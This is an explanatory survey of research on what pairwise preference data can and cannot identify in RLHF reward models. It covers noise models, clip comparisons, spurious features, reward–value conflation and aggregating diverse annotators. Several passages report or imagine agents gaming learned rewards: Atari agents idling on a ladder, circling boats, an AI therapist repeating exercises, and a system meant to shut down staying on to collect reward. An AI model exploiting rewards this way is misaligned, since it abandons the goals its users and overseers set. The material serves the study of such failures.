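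Skalse and colleagues stress that what can be learned from an evaluator's errors depends heavily on the exact form of those errors and on unlimited repetitions of each comparison. Suppose that the patient knows exactly what she prefers but presses the wrong button 12% of the time, so she chooses the better outcome 88% of the time for every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies a gap of 2 between no relief and partial relief, 2 between partial and full relief, and 2 between none and full. The model requires the third gap to equal the sum of the first two, so an observer with enough repetitions could reject it. If she compares each pair only once, this mismatch is much harder to notice.

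### Comparing clips of behaviour

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents often show people pairs of short clips. The researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, apart from some noise. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that under this assumption, unlimited comparisons can fail to identify even the optimal policies. The paper considers pairs of clips with the same number of steps and identifies three situations in which this failure occurs.

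Comparisons between two outcomes can fail to determine which action is best, even when the evaluator makes no errors. In one paper's example, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing is worth −10, and winning is worth either 11 or 9. The evaluator ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, but the risk is worth taking only if winning is worth 11.

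Knox and colleagues prove that the patient's problem can also arise without any element of chance. Suppose an agent can quit, for a reward of −10, or finish its task in two steps, and the evaluator compares single steps. If each step towards finishing has a reward of −4, finishing totals −8 and is better than quitting. If each step has a reward of −6, finishing totals −12 and quitting is better. In both cases the evaluator ranks the two steps equally and prefers either to quitting, so her choices are the same.

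When tasks vary in length, comparisons between clips of equal length can fail to determine the best behavior, even if the evaluator makes errors of a known kind. Suppose the evaluator compares two clips of n steps each. If we add a constant c to the reward for every step, both totals rise by cn, so the increase cancels and her choices stay the same. But the increase doesn't cancel between whole tasks of different lengths. For example, if an agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, it does best to reach the goal quickly. If we add 2 to each step, it gets +1 per step and does better by putting off the goal.

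| | −1 per step | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two 3-step clips | −3 − (−3) = 0 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Return for reaching the goal in 5 steps | −5 | 5 |
| Return for reaching the goal in 50 steps | −50 | 50 |

The agent should hurry to the goal under the original reward and stay away from it under the new one. In Knox and colleagues' grid-world experiments, the usual method did catastrophically badly without a stopgap for this problem, with both simulated and human evaluators. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers often make every task last a fixed number of steps, which makes the constant harmless. Comparing clips of different lengths would also help, because the constant would no longer cancel, so this failure is compatible with Skalse and colleagues' result for fragments of any length.

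The remaining failure is that comparing single-step clips provides no evidence about the discount factor, because discounting affects only later steps. In the earlier example of the job with a signing bonus, the rewards were 3 for taking the job, −1 for staying and −4 for leaving. Single-step comparisons can reveal the differences between these rewards, but they fit both a discount factor of 0.5, at which someone with those rewards should take the job, and one of 0.9, at which she should turn it down. RLHF for language models usually treats a whole answer as one step. This does no harm if nothing comes after the answer, but it matters for an assistant that must weigh a good answer now against a better result later in the conversation.

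All three proofs assume that evaluators consider only the rewards within the clip. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons identify the optimal policies if evaluators instead judge how far each clip's decisions fall short of the best ones. That judgment also depends on what evaluators expect to happen after the clip ends.

### Adding a fixed standard

Comparing two answers shows which is better, but both could be bad. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, propose to collect judgements of single answers as well. They model the value that an evaluator sees in an answer as a draw from a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. Their aim is to represent disagreement between annotators, but the mathematics is the same for one evaluator whose opinion wavers. The probability that she prefers A to B is

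P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the amount of noise, but here it can vary between answers, and this makes the scale ambiguous as well as the zero point. Means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 lead her to choose A 92% of the time. So do means of 4 and 0 with standard deviations of 2, and so do means of 12 and 10 with standard deviations of 1.

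To remove this ambiguity, Fang and colleagues add two thresholds, which they call anchors. One could think of them as "acceptable" and "good". If the thresholds are t₁ and t₂, an answer passes threshold tₖ with probability Φ((r − tₖ)/s). Let zₖ be the number for which Φ(zₖ) equals this probability. Two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns, and the solution is

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s z₁.

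With the thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer that is acceptable 84% of the time and good 50% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If it is acceptable only 69% of the time but still good 50% of the time, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. The proof doesn't use the comparisons, because the thresholds are enough to identify the mean and standard deviation.

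The thresholds also remove each prompt's arbitrary constant if they mean the same thing for every prompt. If an evaluator held poems to an amateur's standard and programs to a professional's, the constants would remain. The method also assumes a normal distribution. A third threshold would provide a check on this assumption, but two can't test it, because some mean and standard deviation will fit any two percentages as long as more answers pass the lower threshold than the higher one.

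In the experiments, the threshold labels came from an existing reward model or from a language model acting as judge. With one set of training data, accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, was 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model, 73.2% for a normal model without thresholds, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with thresholds. These results don't show how much of the gain comes from better identification, because the labels also gave the new models information about another system's judgments of what a good answer is. If those judgments differ from the evaluator's, the thresholds set the zero point in the wrong place.

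### Features that always go together

Comparisons also can't determine the value of something that never varies between the options. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as correctness and length, the difference in reward between two answers depends only on how their features differ. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons therefore identify only the weights, or combinations of weights, that affect these differences. In a reward model, the features are the language model's internal representation of a prompt and answer. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA and 12,288 for GPT-3. To determine 4,096 weights, a developer needs at least 4,096 comparisons in which the features differ in independent ways.

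Suppose every training comparison pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer is always 100 words longer. Three rewards then fit the comparisons equally well.

| Reward for being correct | Reward per 100 extra words | Chooses long correct over short wrong | Chooses short correct over long wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

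The evaluator never saw a short correct answer next to a long wrong one, so her choices can't show which row is right. This can matter in reinforcement learning, because a language model rewarded for length may start to produce long wrong answers. Researchers call a feature *spurious* if it predicts the evaluator's choices without being a reason for them.

More varied comparisons would separate length from correctness, as in the PRISM example, but they may not help with features that nobody has thought of. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to filter out spurious features without naming them in advance. Their method, CausalRM, splits the internal representation into a causal part and a non-causal part, and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. Training does three further things:

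- It penalises the amount of information in the causal part, so that irrelevant details tend to drop out.
- It requires the two parts together to contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation.
- It trains a second network to predict the evaluator's choices from the non-causal part, and adjusts the split to make those predictions fail.

CausalRM assumes that the evaluator's reward doesn't depend on the non-causal features, and that training can identify those features. To test the method, Yang and colleagues added a spurious feature to a dialogue dataset, putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained reward models on this data and tested them on data where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. A standard reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6% with unmodified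 data to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell from 72.3% to 70.6%.

This is a good result, but the evaluator's choices don't explain it. In the altered training data, the phrase helps predict which answer won, so a reward that counts it fits the labels better than one that ignores it. The second network doesn't help exclude the phrase, because it pushes predictive features out of the non-causal part, and the phrase is predictive. The phrase may have had little effect because of the limit on information in the causal part. That limit is an assumption about what evaluators' reasons look like, and it was right here because the researchers had planted the phrase. An evaluator who liked answers to open that way could have produced the same labels, and CausalRM would then have discarded something she valued.

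## Can choices separate ends from means?

Unlike spurious features, some features do matter to the evaluator, but only because of what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she simply enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. But she may prefer the taste of ice cream and eat vegetables for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

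A *terminal goal* is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something she wants because it leads to something else. Ideally, a reward function contains only terminal goals, and the agent works out which instrumental goals are worth pursuing. If the function also rewards instrumental goals, the agent may be able to get that reward without ever achieving the terminal goals.

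### Judging a clip by where it ends

Someone comparing two clips of a chess game will probably prefer the one that ends in a stronger position, even if neither clip shows anybody winning. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore propose that people score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(sₙ₋₁) + V(sₙ)

Here s₀ to sₙ are the states in the clip. V(sₙ) is the value the person places on being in the last state, including that state's own reward and everything she expects to follow. She chooses between clips according to the Bradley–Terry model, with this score as the reward. The standard method uses the same model but counts only the rewards within each clip.

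Marklund and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, this mistake makes the standard method learn a reward function over states that equals the value function V plus a constant. In this case, each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, chains of such comparisons link all the states, and the data are unlimited.

A person choosing between a step from s to x and a step from s to y compares r(s) + V(x) with r(s) + V(y). The r(s) cancels, so her choice depends only on V(x) − V(y), which the standard method interprets as r(x) − r(y). With longer clips, the fitted reward is some mixture of reward and value.

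### The application that never goes in

A problem with three states shows how much damage this can do. Suppose an AI assistant handles a laboratory's grant applications. On each day of waiting, there is a 1% chance that a call for proposals opens and the assistant can start drafting. Each day of drafting costs the laboratory 1. If the assistant submits the draft, the laboratory wins a grant worth 20 the next day and then goes back to waiting. The assistant can also ignore calls, or keep redrafting instead of submitting.

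The best policy is to answer every call and submit immediately. An average cycle then has 100 days of waiting, one of drafting and one of winning, so the laboratory gains 19 in 102 days, or about 0.19 a day. The worst policy is to redraft forever, which yields −1 a day.

Now suppose a designer thinks drafting deserves some credit and gives it a reward of 1 instead of −1. The normal cycle yields a total reward of 21 over 102 days, or 0.21 a day, but redrafting forever yields 1 a day, so the assistant never submits. Any drafting reward above 0.2 has this effect. If the average wait were only 15 days, the drafting reward would have to exceed 1.25.

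A learned reward can go wrong in the same way. If we set the value of waiting to 0, the value of winning is 19.8, the 20 from the grant minus the average daily gain of 0.2. Drafting comes one day earlier and has a cost of 1, so its value is 18.6. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function *conflates* reward and value if it is a weighted average of the two, possibly rescaled and shifted by a constant. The table shows what the assistant would earn under different mixtures.

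| Share of value in the mixture | Reward for drafting | Reward for winning | Redrafting for ever, per day | Normal cycle, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 20 | −1 | 0.19 |
| 5% | −0.02 | 20.0 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 20.0 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 18.6 | 19.8 | 18.6 | 0.38 |

The assistant switches to endless redrafting when value makes up about 6% of the mixture. If the grant were worth 200 and the average wait were 1,000 days, 0.6% would be enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if the prize is large enough and the wait long enough.

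The bottom row shows what the standard method would learn from single-step comparisons. With these values, the assistant redrafts forever if the grant is worth more than about 1.01, which is true of almost every grant worth applying for. A real dataset could not give an estimate as precise as 18.6 for the drafting reward, because the annotator would almost never prefer waiting another day to starting a draft. But any clearly positive reward for drafting leads to the same behaviour.

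Two properties of the environment produce this result. The assistant can't often visit the state with the high reward, winning. It can visit another state, drafting, as often as it likes, and drafting has a high value but a reward well below average.

The theorem about small shares covers only this three-state problem, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also warn that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. They still expect the rewards people anticipate to influence the learned reward heavily.

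### Stuck on the ladder

Some evidence comes from agents that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level. According to Marklund and colleagues, the learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung instead of going on. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect the reward for completing it only once, but it can stay on the ladder indefinitely.

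In another game, Private Eye, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed him. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward function also rewarded the agent for almost catching the suspect, which they count as a separate error.

Designers have made the same mistake when writing reward functions by hand. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal without arriving. In 2016 Amodei and Clark described a boat-racing agent that got rewards for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same few targets, and never finished the lap.

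Agents do exploit rewards for means in these cases, but the cases come from games and simulations and aren't evidence of how common the problem is in current systems. A language model trained on one answer at a time has little opportunity to linger in a valuable state. The risk seems greater when training covers a long conversation or task.

Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. A reward model fitted to comparisons of therapy transcripts would probably reward these short exercises. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI therapist could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. The provider would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then start repeating some other means instead.

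They also apply the argument to a system whose only task is to shut itself down. If it gets a reward for each step towards shutting down, it may earn the most reward by staying on and continuing to take such steps.

### Judging decisions

Anticipated rewards can affect people's choices without causing this kind of harm. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which here means how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones. If the outcome of every action is certain, a clip's regret is the value of its first state minus its bootstrapped return.

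In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape incurs a penalty within a clip, so the standard method predicts that people will prefer the first clip. A regret-based model predicts that they will prefer the second, which seems much more likely.

To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with known rewards, expressed in dollars, and collected 1,812 choices that 50 of them made between clips. The standard model had an average prediction error of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in reward within the clips, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's position improved more. That is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards within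 a clip, at least in a game they have just learned. But this comparison combined the values of the first and last states, so it doesn't show whether people take the first state's value into account.

An annotator's preferences can depend on whether she judges by bootstrapped return or by regret. Suppose she compares a day of pointless redrafting with a day of waiting when no call opens. If she judges by bootstrapped return, redrafting scores −1 + 18.6 = 17.6 because the day ends with a grant within reach, and waiting scores 0, so she almost always prefers redrafting. If she judges by regret, redrafting has a regret of 1.2 and waiting has none, so she prefers waiting 77% of the time.

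Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examine what the standard method learns from people who judge by regret. When it fits a number to each pair of state and action, it learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any other. In the grant problem, another day of redrafting has an advantage of −1.2, ignoring calls has −0.2, and everything else has 0.

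Mistaking the exact advantage for a reward is harmless. The advantage is never above 0, so an agent does best by always taking an action whose advantage is 0, and those are the actions that were already optimal. The advantage is the original reward after potential shaping with V as the potential. The shaping rewards the agent for moving to a better state but not for remaining there, whereas a reward equal to V would reward it again every day that it stays.

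The learned advantage is only approximate, however, so its value for the best action in a state may be above or below zero. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't correct an error that is the same for every action. If an agent can return to a state it has left, and the learned advantages around that loop add up to more than zero, it does best to repeat the loop forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, it does best to end the task, even when it should continue.

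Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. They compared an agent that used the learned advantages as rewards with one that took the action with the highest advantage in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total reward correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Including steps after the end of the task, where nothing happens and the reward is zero, helped by moving the best advantages closer to zero, but it did not remove the error completely.

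On this account, treating each of a chatbot's answers as a single step may do less harm than it seems to. If annotators judge by regret, they have already considered the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring answer at each turn is correct, provided that the annotators can tell how the conversation is likely to go.

### Which data would separate them?

Marklund and Van Roy's main objection to relying on regret is that people can hold false beliefs. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, so she prefers clips in which it heads left. A learner that models her as knowing the real map will infer that she wants the robot at the left edge.

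Their alternative is to fit the reward r and the value V as two separate functions. V can then represent what the person expects, whether or not she is right. Single steps from the same state are no use for this, because r(s) cancels and only V affects the choice. Clips that end in the same state are much more useful, because V cancels instead. For example, an annotator might compare these two sequences:

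- drafting, drafting, winning
- waiting, drafting, winning

Both sequences end with the grant, so they differ only on the first day. She prefers the second 73% of the time, which shows that she would rather wait than draft. Single-step comparisons could not show this directly.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One of them believed that the robot could pass through the outer wall and come out on the other side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. When the two clips in every pair ended in different states, the method needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Pairs that ended in the same state made learning faster, especially when the values were large compared with the rewards. The simulated people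 chose exactly as the method assumed, so the test doesn't show how well it would work with real people. If people judge by regret and have false beliefs, fitting r and V separately can still give the wrong reward.

Given what the annotator expects, a learner can also correct the standard method's result. The reward in a state is its value minus the expected value of the next state, plus a constant. For waiting, drafting and winning, these differences are −0.2, −1.2 and 19.8. Adding the constant, 0.2, to each gives the true rewards of 0, −1 and 20.

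Another way to separate ends from means is to change how well the options serve an end. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream 73% of the time, which implies a difference of 1 in favour of vegetables. She could enjoy vegetables more by 1, or she could enjoy ice cream more by 1 and value the health benefit of vegetables at 2. If she is then offered an ice cream that is just as healthy, she will still choose vegetables 73% of the time if she enjoys them more, but only 27% of the time if she was eating them for her health.

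The test depends on what Alice believes about the ice cream. If she doesn't trust the label, she may keep choosing vegetables for her health, and the assistant will wrongly conclude that she likes the taste. The assistant also has to suspect that health is her reason before it can think of offering a healthy ice cream. Comparing clips with the same ending avoids this guess, but the clips must show everything Alice cares about, and the effects of a diet on her health may take decades to appear.

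## What can pooled answers say about the people who gave them?

A reward model usually learns from many annotators. The standard method fits a single reward function to all their choices without using information about who made each one. If the annotators want different things, the fitted reward may not describe any of them.

Suppose annotators compare answers A and B to the same prompt. A majority of 60% prefer A by 2 units of reward, the other 40% prefer B by 4, and all of them make logistic errors with β = 1. Someone in the majority chooses A 88.1% of the time and someone in the minority 1.8% of the time, so A wins 0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 1.8% = 53.6% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives A a higher reward than B by log(0.536/0.464), or about 0.14. But B has the higher mean reward across annotators, because A's mean reward minus B's is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4.

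| Population | A wins | Fitted reward favours | Mean reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer A by 2, 40% prefer B by 4 | 53.6% | A by 0.14 | B by 0.4 |
| Everyone prefers A by 0.14 | 53.6% | A by 0.14 | A by 0.14 |

In the second population, the developer can give everyone A, and the choice matters little. In the first, nearly everyone cares which answer they get, and the developer would do best to give different people different answers. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only confirm the 53.6%, not show which population the developer has.

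*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, demonstrates the problem with simulated data. Two groups had opposing preferences over five attributes, and a single Bradley–Terry model learned from their pooled choices. When the conflict was strong, the model gave all five attributes a weight near zero, as if nobody cared about them. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on the pooled choices but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group. If these are errors in predicted probabilities, the model was typically off by about 9 percentage points for the population and 25 for a group. In a second test, the ratio of the two errors rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups grew more diverse. The paper recommends that researchers disclose which groups their data contain and how well they can predict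 each group's choices.

There is also some evidence from real annotators that averages hide differences between groups. *MixDPO* (2026) examined a small language model trained by DPO on PRISM and on another dataset, Community Alignment. The model favoured the annotators' chosen answers more strongly for some education levels than for others, and results tended to be worse than average for the groups with the fewest comparisons. This doesn't show that the groups want opposite things, because a shortage of data could produce the same pattern without any conflict of values.

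A model can match a population as a whole and still misrepresent the groups within it. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that reproduces a population's 50–50 split exactly but reverses the split in both subgroups, an error of 60 percentage points in each.

### What the fitted reward measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week and the instructions she was following. They also treat random errors as hidden context, so in their model a person always picks the higher-reward option once the context is fixed.

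With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the standard method provably ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats another answer from the set. This corresponds to a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below them. The ranking matches the one by mean reward if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer, but it may not if some answers divide people more than others.

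Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions and asks its users which content they prefer. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of reward from reading about it and 20% gain 20. The mean gain is 3.2, but users prefer the answer without the grant information in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't conclude that the mean is always better, since it could let a few people with extreme preferences decide for everyone.

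The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer compares. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups and three answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

When answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers in the dataset, the standard method ranks answer 2 highest. When it makes up 4%, the method ranks answer 1 highest, because answer 1 beats answer 3 more often than answer 2 does. Nobody's preferences have changed, and unlimited data wouldn't remove the effect.

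This can also happen with real opinions. Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of groups of respondents for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option came up for comparison could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the comparisons' probability from some options to others was enough to change the ranking.

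The method can also favour answers that nobody likes much. In another example, a third of people want long summaries, a third want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have a higher mean reward, but the standard method chooses medium ones.

Hidden context can matter even if the annotators all agree. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which people chose the more helpful answer with comparisons in which they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both.

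One remedy is to estimate a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A developer can then avoid answers that score very badly under part of the distribution. One version reduced the jailbreak rate from 25% to 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. A wide distribution is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether annotators disagree with one another or are individually unsure.

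Because pooling answers resembles voting, annotators also have a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants answer 1 to beat answer 2 can vote against answer 2 in every comparison, even when she likes the alternative less, so her choices reflect both her tactics and her values.

### The average isn't in the data

Shirali and colleagues argue that a developer who must train one policy for everybody should maximise the average reward across groups. They prove that nobody can learn even the ranking of answers by average reward from anonymous comparisons if there are at least two groups and the probability of a choice varies continuously with the difference in reward. In the 60/40 example, A wins 53.6% of the time in both populations in the table, so an algorithm must give the same ranking for both and will be wrong about one of them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* measures the possible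 loss as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average reward and the average reward that a method achieves.

Comparing more answers can show that a single reward doesn't fit. Suppose both groups also compare B with a third answer, C, and each group's reward difference between B and C is the same as between A and B. B then beats C 53.6% of the time. A single reward would favour A over C by 0.29, so A would win 57.1% of those comparisons, but the two groups together would choose A 58.9% of the time. An observer would need several thousand comparisons to notice the difference, and it still wouldn't reveal the cause, because one person can also make choices that no Bradley–Terry model fits, as the patient who sometimes pressed the wrong button did.

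A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can recover the average. In one method that Shirali and colleagues propose, someone from every group labels each pair, and the developer uses only the pairs on which they all agree. If a panel of five has three people from the majority and two from the minority, and their errors are logistic, the odds that a unanimous panel chose A rather than B are the product of the members' individual odds. The log odds are therefore the sum of the members' differences in reward, 3 × 2 − 2 × 4 = −2. Dividing by five gives the correct average, −0.4.

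But only about one panel in 540 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any method of this type that reliably finds the best policy must discard every disagreement. The alternative is to train a reward model for each group and average them, which uses all the data but takes more computation. In a test with simulated annotators who cared only about length, using unanimous labels increased a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The same change improved DPO from 67.4% to 71.7%.

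### Asking twice, and accepting "neither"

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what a split between annotators shows when the developer assumes nothing about the form of their rewards. They describe the responses to a question with three numbers:

- μ, the overall lean, is the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B.
- τ, persistent disagreement, is the variance of this lean from person to person.
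- α is the share of responses that would be "neither" if the form allowed it. They assume that people who have to choose anyway flip a fair coin.

Anonymous choices between two options provably determine only μ, unless everyone always makes the same choice. The choices are consistent with any α up to 1 − |μ| and, for each such α, any τ up to 1 − α − μ². When A wins 53.6% of the time, μ is 0.07 and α can be as high as 0.93, so as many as 93% of responses could be coin flips by people with no preference.

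When annotators split exactly 50–50 between two options, they may all be wavering, they may belong to two camps that never change their minds, or none of them may have a preference. Saravanan and colleagues suggest treating the disagreement as noise in the first case, personalising the answers in the second, and asking for more information in the third. A developer who has only the anonymous choices can't tell which case applies.

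Asking people the same question twice shows whether they are split into camps or each waver between answers. In the 60/40 population, 86% of people would give the same answer both times. If everyone preferred A by 0.14, only 50% would. Saravanan and colleagues show that τ is twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person's two answers differ. In the 60/40 population, these rates are 49.7% and 14.0%, so τ is 2 × (0.497 − 0.140) = 0.71.

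Knowing τ still isn't enough to find the average reward. Suppose half of the annotators prefer A by 3.14 and half prefer B by 2.06. As before, A wins 53.6% of comparisons and people repeat their answers 86% of the time, but the mean reward now favours A by 0.54. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much rewards vary between people, and adjust DPO for this variation. They present the result as an approximation to the average and don't claim that it identifies the average.

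Letting people answer "neither" reveals α directly. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues gave their method 512 anonymous choices for each question, plus between 2 and 64 repeated pairs and the same number of answers that allowed "neither". With anonymous choices alone, the method was little better than chance at picking the right response out of three. It reliably distinguished all three only when it had both the repeated pairs and the answers that allowed "neither".

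The simulated annotators behaved exactly as the theory assumes, but real ones may not. Someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make a passing whim look like a lasting preference. An annotator in a hurry may click "neither" to save effort. Researchers also have to repeat every question of interest, which is expensive when a dataset contains many thousands of prompts.

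People may answer "neither" for different reasons. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider people who judge a decision rule by several priorities, each of which has authority for them. Such a person may be unable to choose because she cares about both sides, while someone else may answer "neither" because he doesn't care about either. Both answers would count towards α.

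### Choosing among three

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) found in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that a third option can help even if each person answers only once. Suppose half of the annotators give short, medium and long summaries rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Each summary then wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, just as if nobody cared about length. Opposite tastes also cancel when the groups are unequal. If 60% of people have one taste and 40% have its exact opposite, their choices between two options look the same as if 20% had the first taste and 80% were indifferent.

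If each annotator picks the best of the three summaries, indifferent people choose the medium one a third of the time. People in the two opposed groups choose it only 12% of the time, because it is neither group's favourite.

Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues to show that such choices can identify the whole distribution of preferences, given unlimited annotators. The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the noise is logistic. The features must vary enough between options, and the options people see mustn't depend on their tastes. The theorem also assumes a technical limit on how often extreme preferences occur.

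In an experiment with simulated users, 30% had one personality, 30% had its exact opposite and 40% had another. Each user answered once, and an algorithm estimated the users' types and trained a model for each type. For the two opposed personalities, the best models predicted choices with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy when users had chosen between two options, and 58.4% for both when they had chosen among three. With the true types known and plenty of data, accuracy was 76.0% and 77.3%. For the remaining personality, having three options made the predictions slightly worse. Three options therefore helped with the groups that two options can't separate, but being able to identify a distribution in theory doesn't mean it can be learned well from one answer per person.

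A developer can instead work out one person's weights directly if that person makes many varied choices, each between two options. But every annotator would then have to make the thousands of comparisons needed to fit a reward model's weights.

Longer rankings also have limits. *MoPLEx* (Li, 2026) models several groups with the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings. When annotators rank m answers, it can be impossible to identify more than m/2 groups, so rankings of four answers may support only two. The result for three options is consistent with this limit because it gets extra information from assuming that the same few weights determine the rewards of all answers. Li proposes making the rankings longer, for instance with comparisons generated by a language model. The method improved the sorting of annotators into groups by an average of 43.7% over simpler methods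 on two datasets. But generated comparisons are only predictions of what annotators would say, and they can be wrong about annotators with unusual views.

Other researchers don't try to find the real groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a method that learns a set of reward functions from anonymous comparisons, so that the share of functions preferring each answer matches the share of annotators who do. This preserves disagreement that a single reward would hide, but even a perfect match doesn't mean the functions describe actual people. If annotators in the summary example split 50–50 on every pair, one function that ranks short above medium above long and another that reverses that order would match the split. So would one function that ranks short above long above medium and another that reverses that order.

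### How much each person counts

Even if the developer solves all these problems, knows who made each choice, and has unlimited choices from each annotator, the developer still can't add up the annotators' rewards without deciding how much each person counts. A person's choices don't determine the scale or zero point of her reward function, which economists usually call her *utility*.

The zero point doesn't matter for a sum, because adding 10 to one person's utilities adds 10 to the total for every option. It does matter for a rule that protects the worst-off person. In the 60/40 example, give each group a utility of 0 for the answer it likes less. The lowest utility is then 0 under either answer. If we add 1 to all the majority's utilities, the rule selects B, and if we add 1 to the minority's instead, it selects A. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted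 sum of rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices. Their result doesn't determine what the weights should be.

The best-known argument for adding utilities leaves the weights open too. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about collective preferences over gambles. It assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that the collective preferences do as well, and that the collective is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The collective utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

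W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + c

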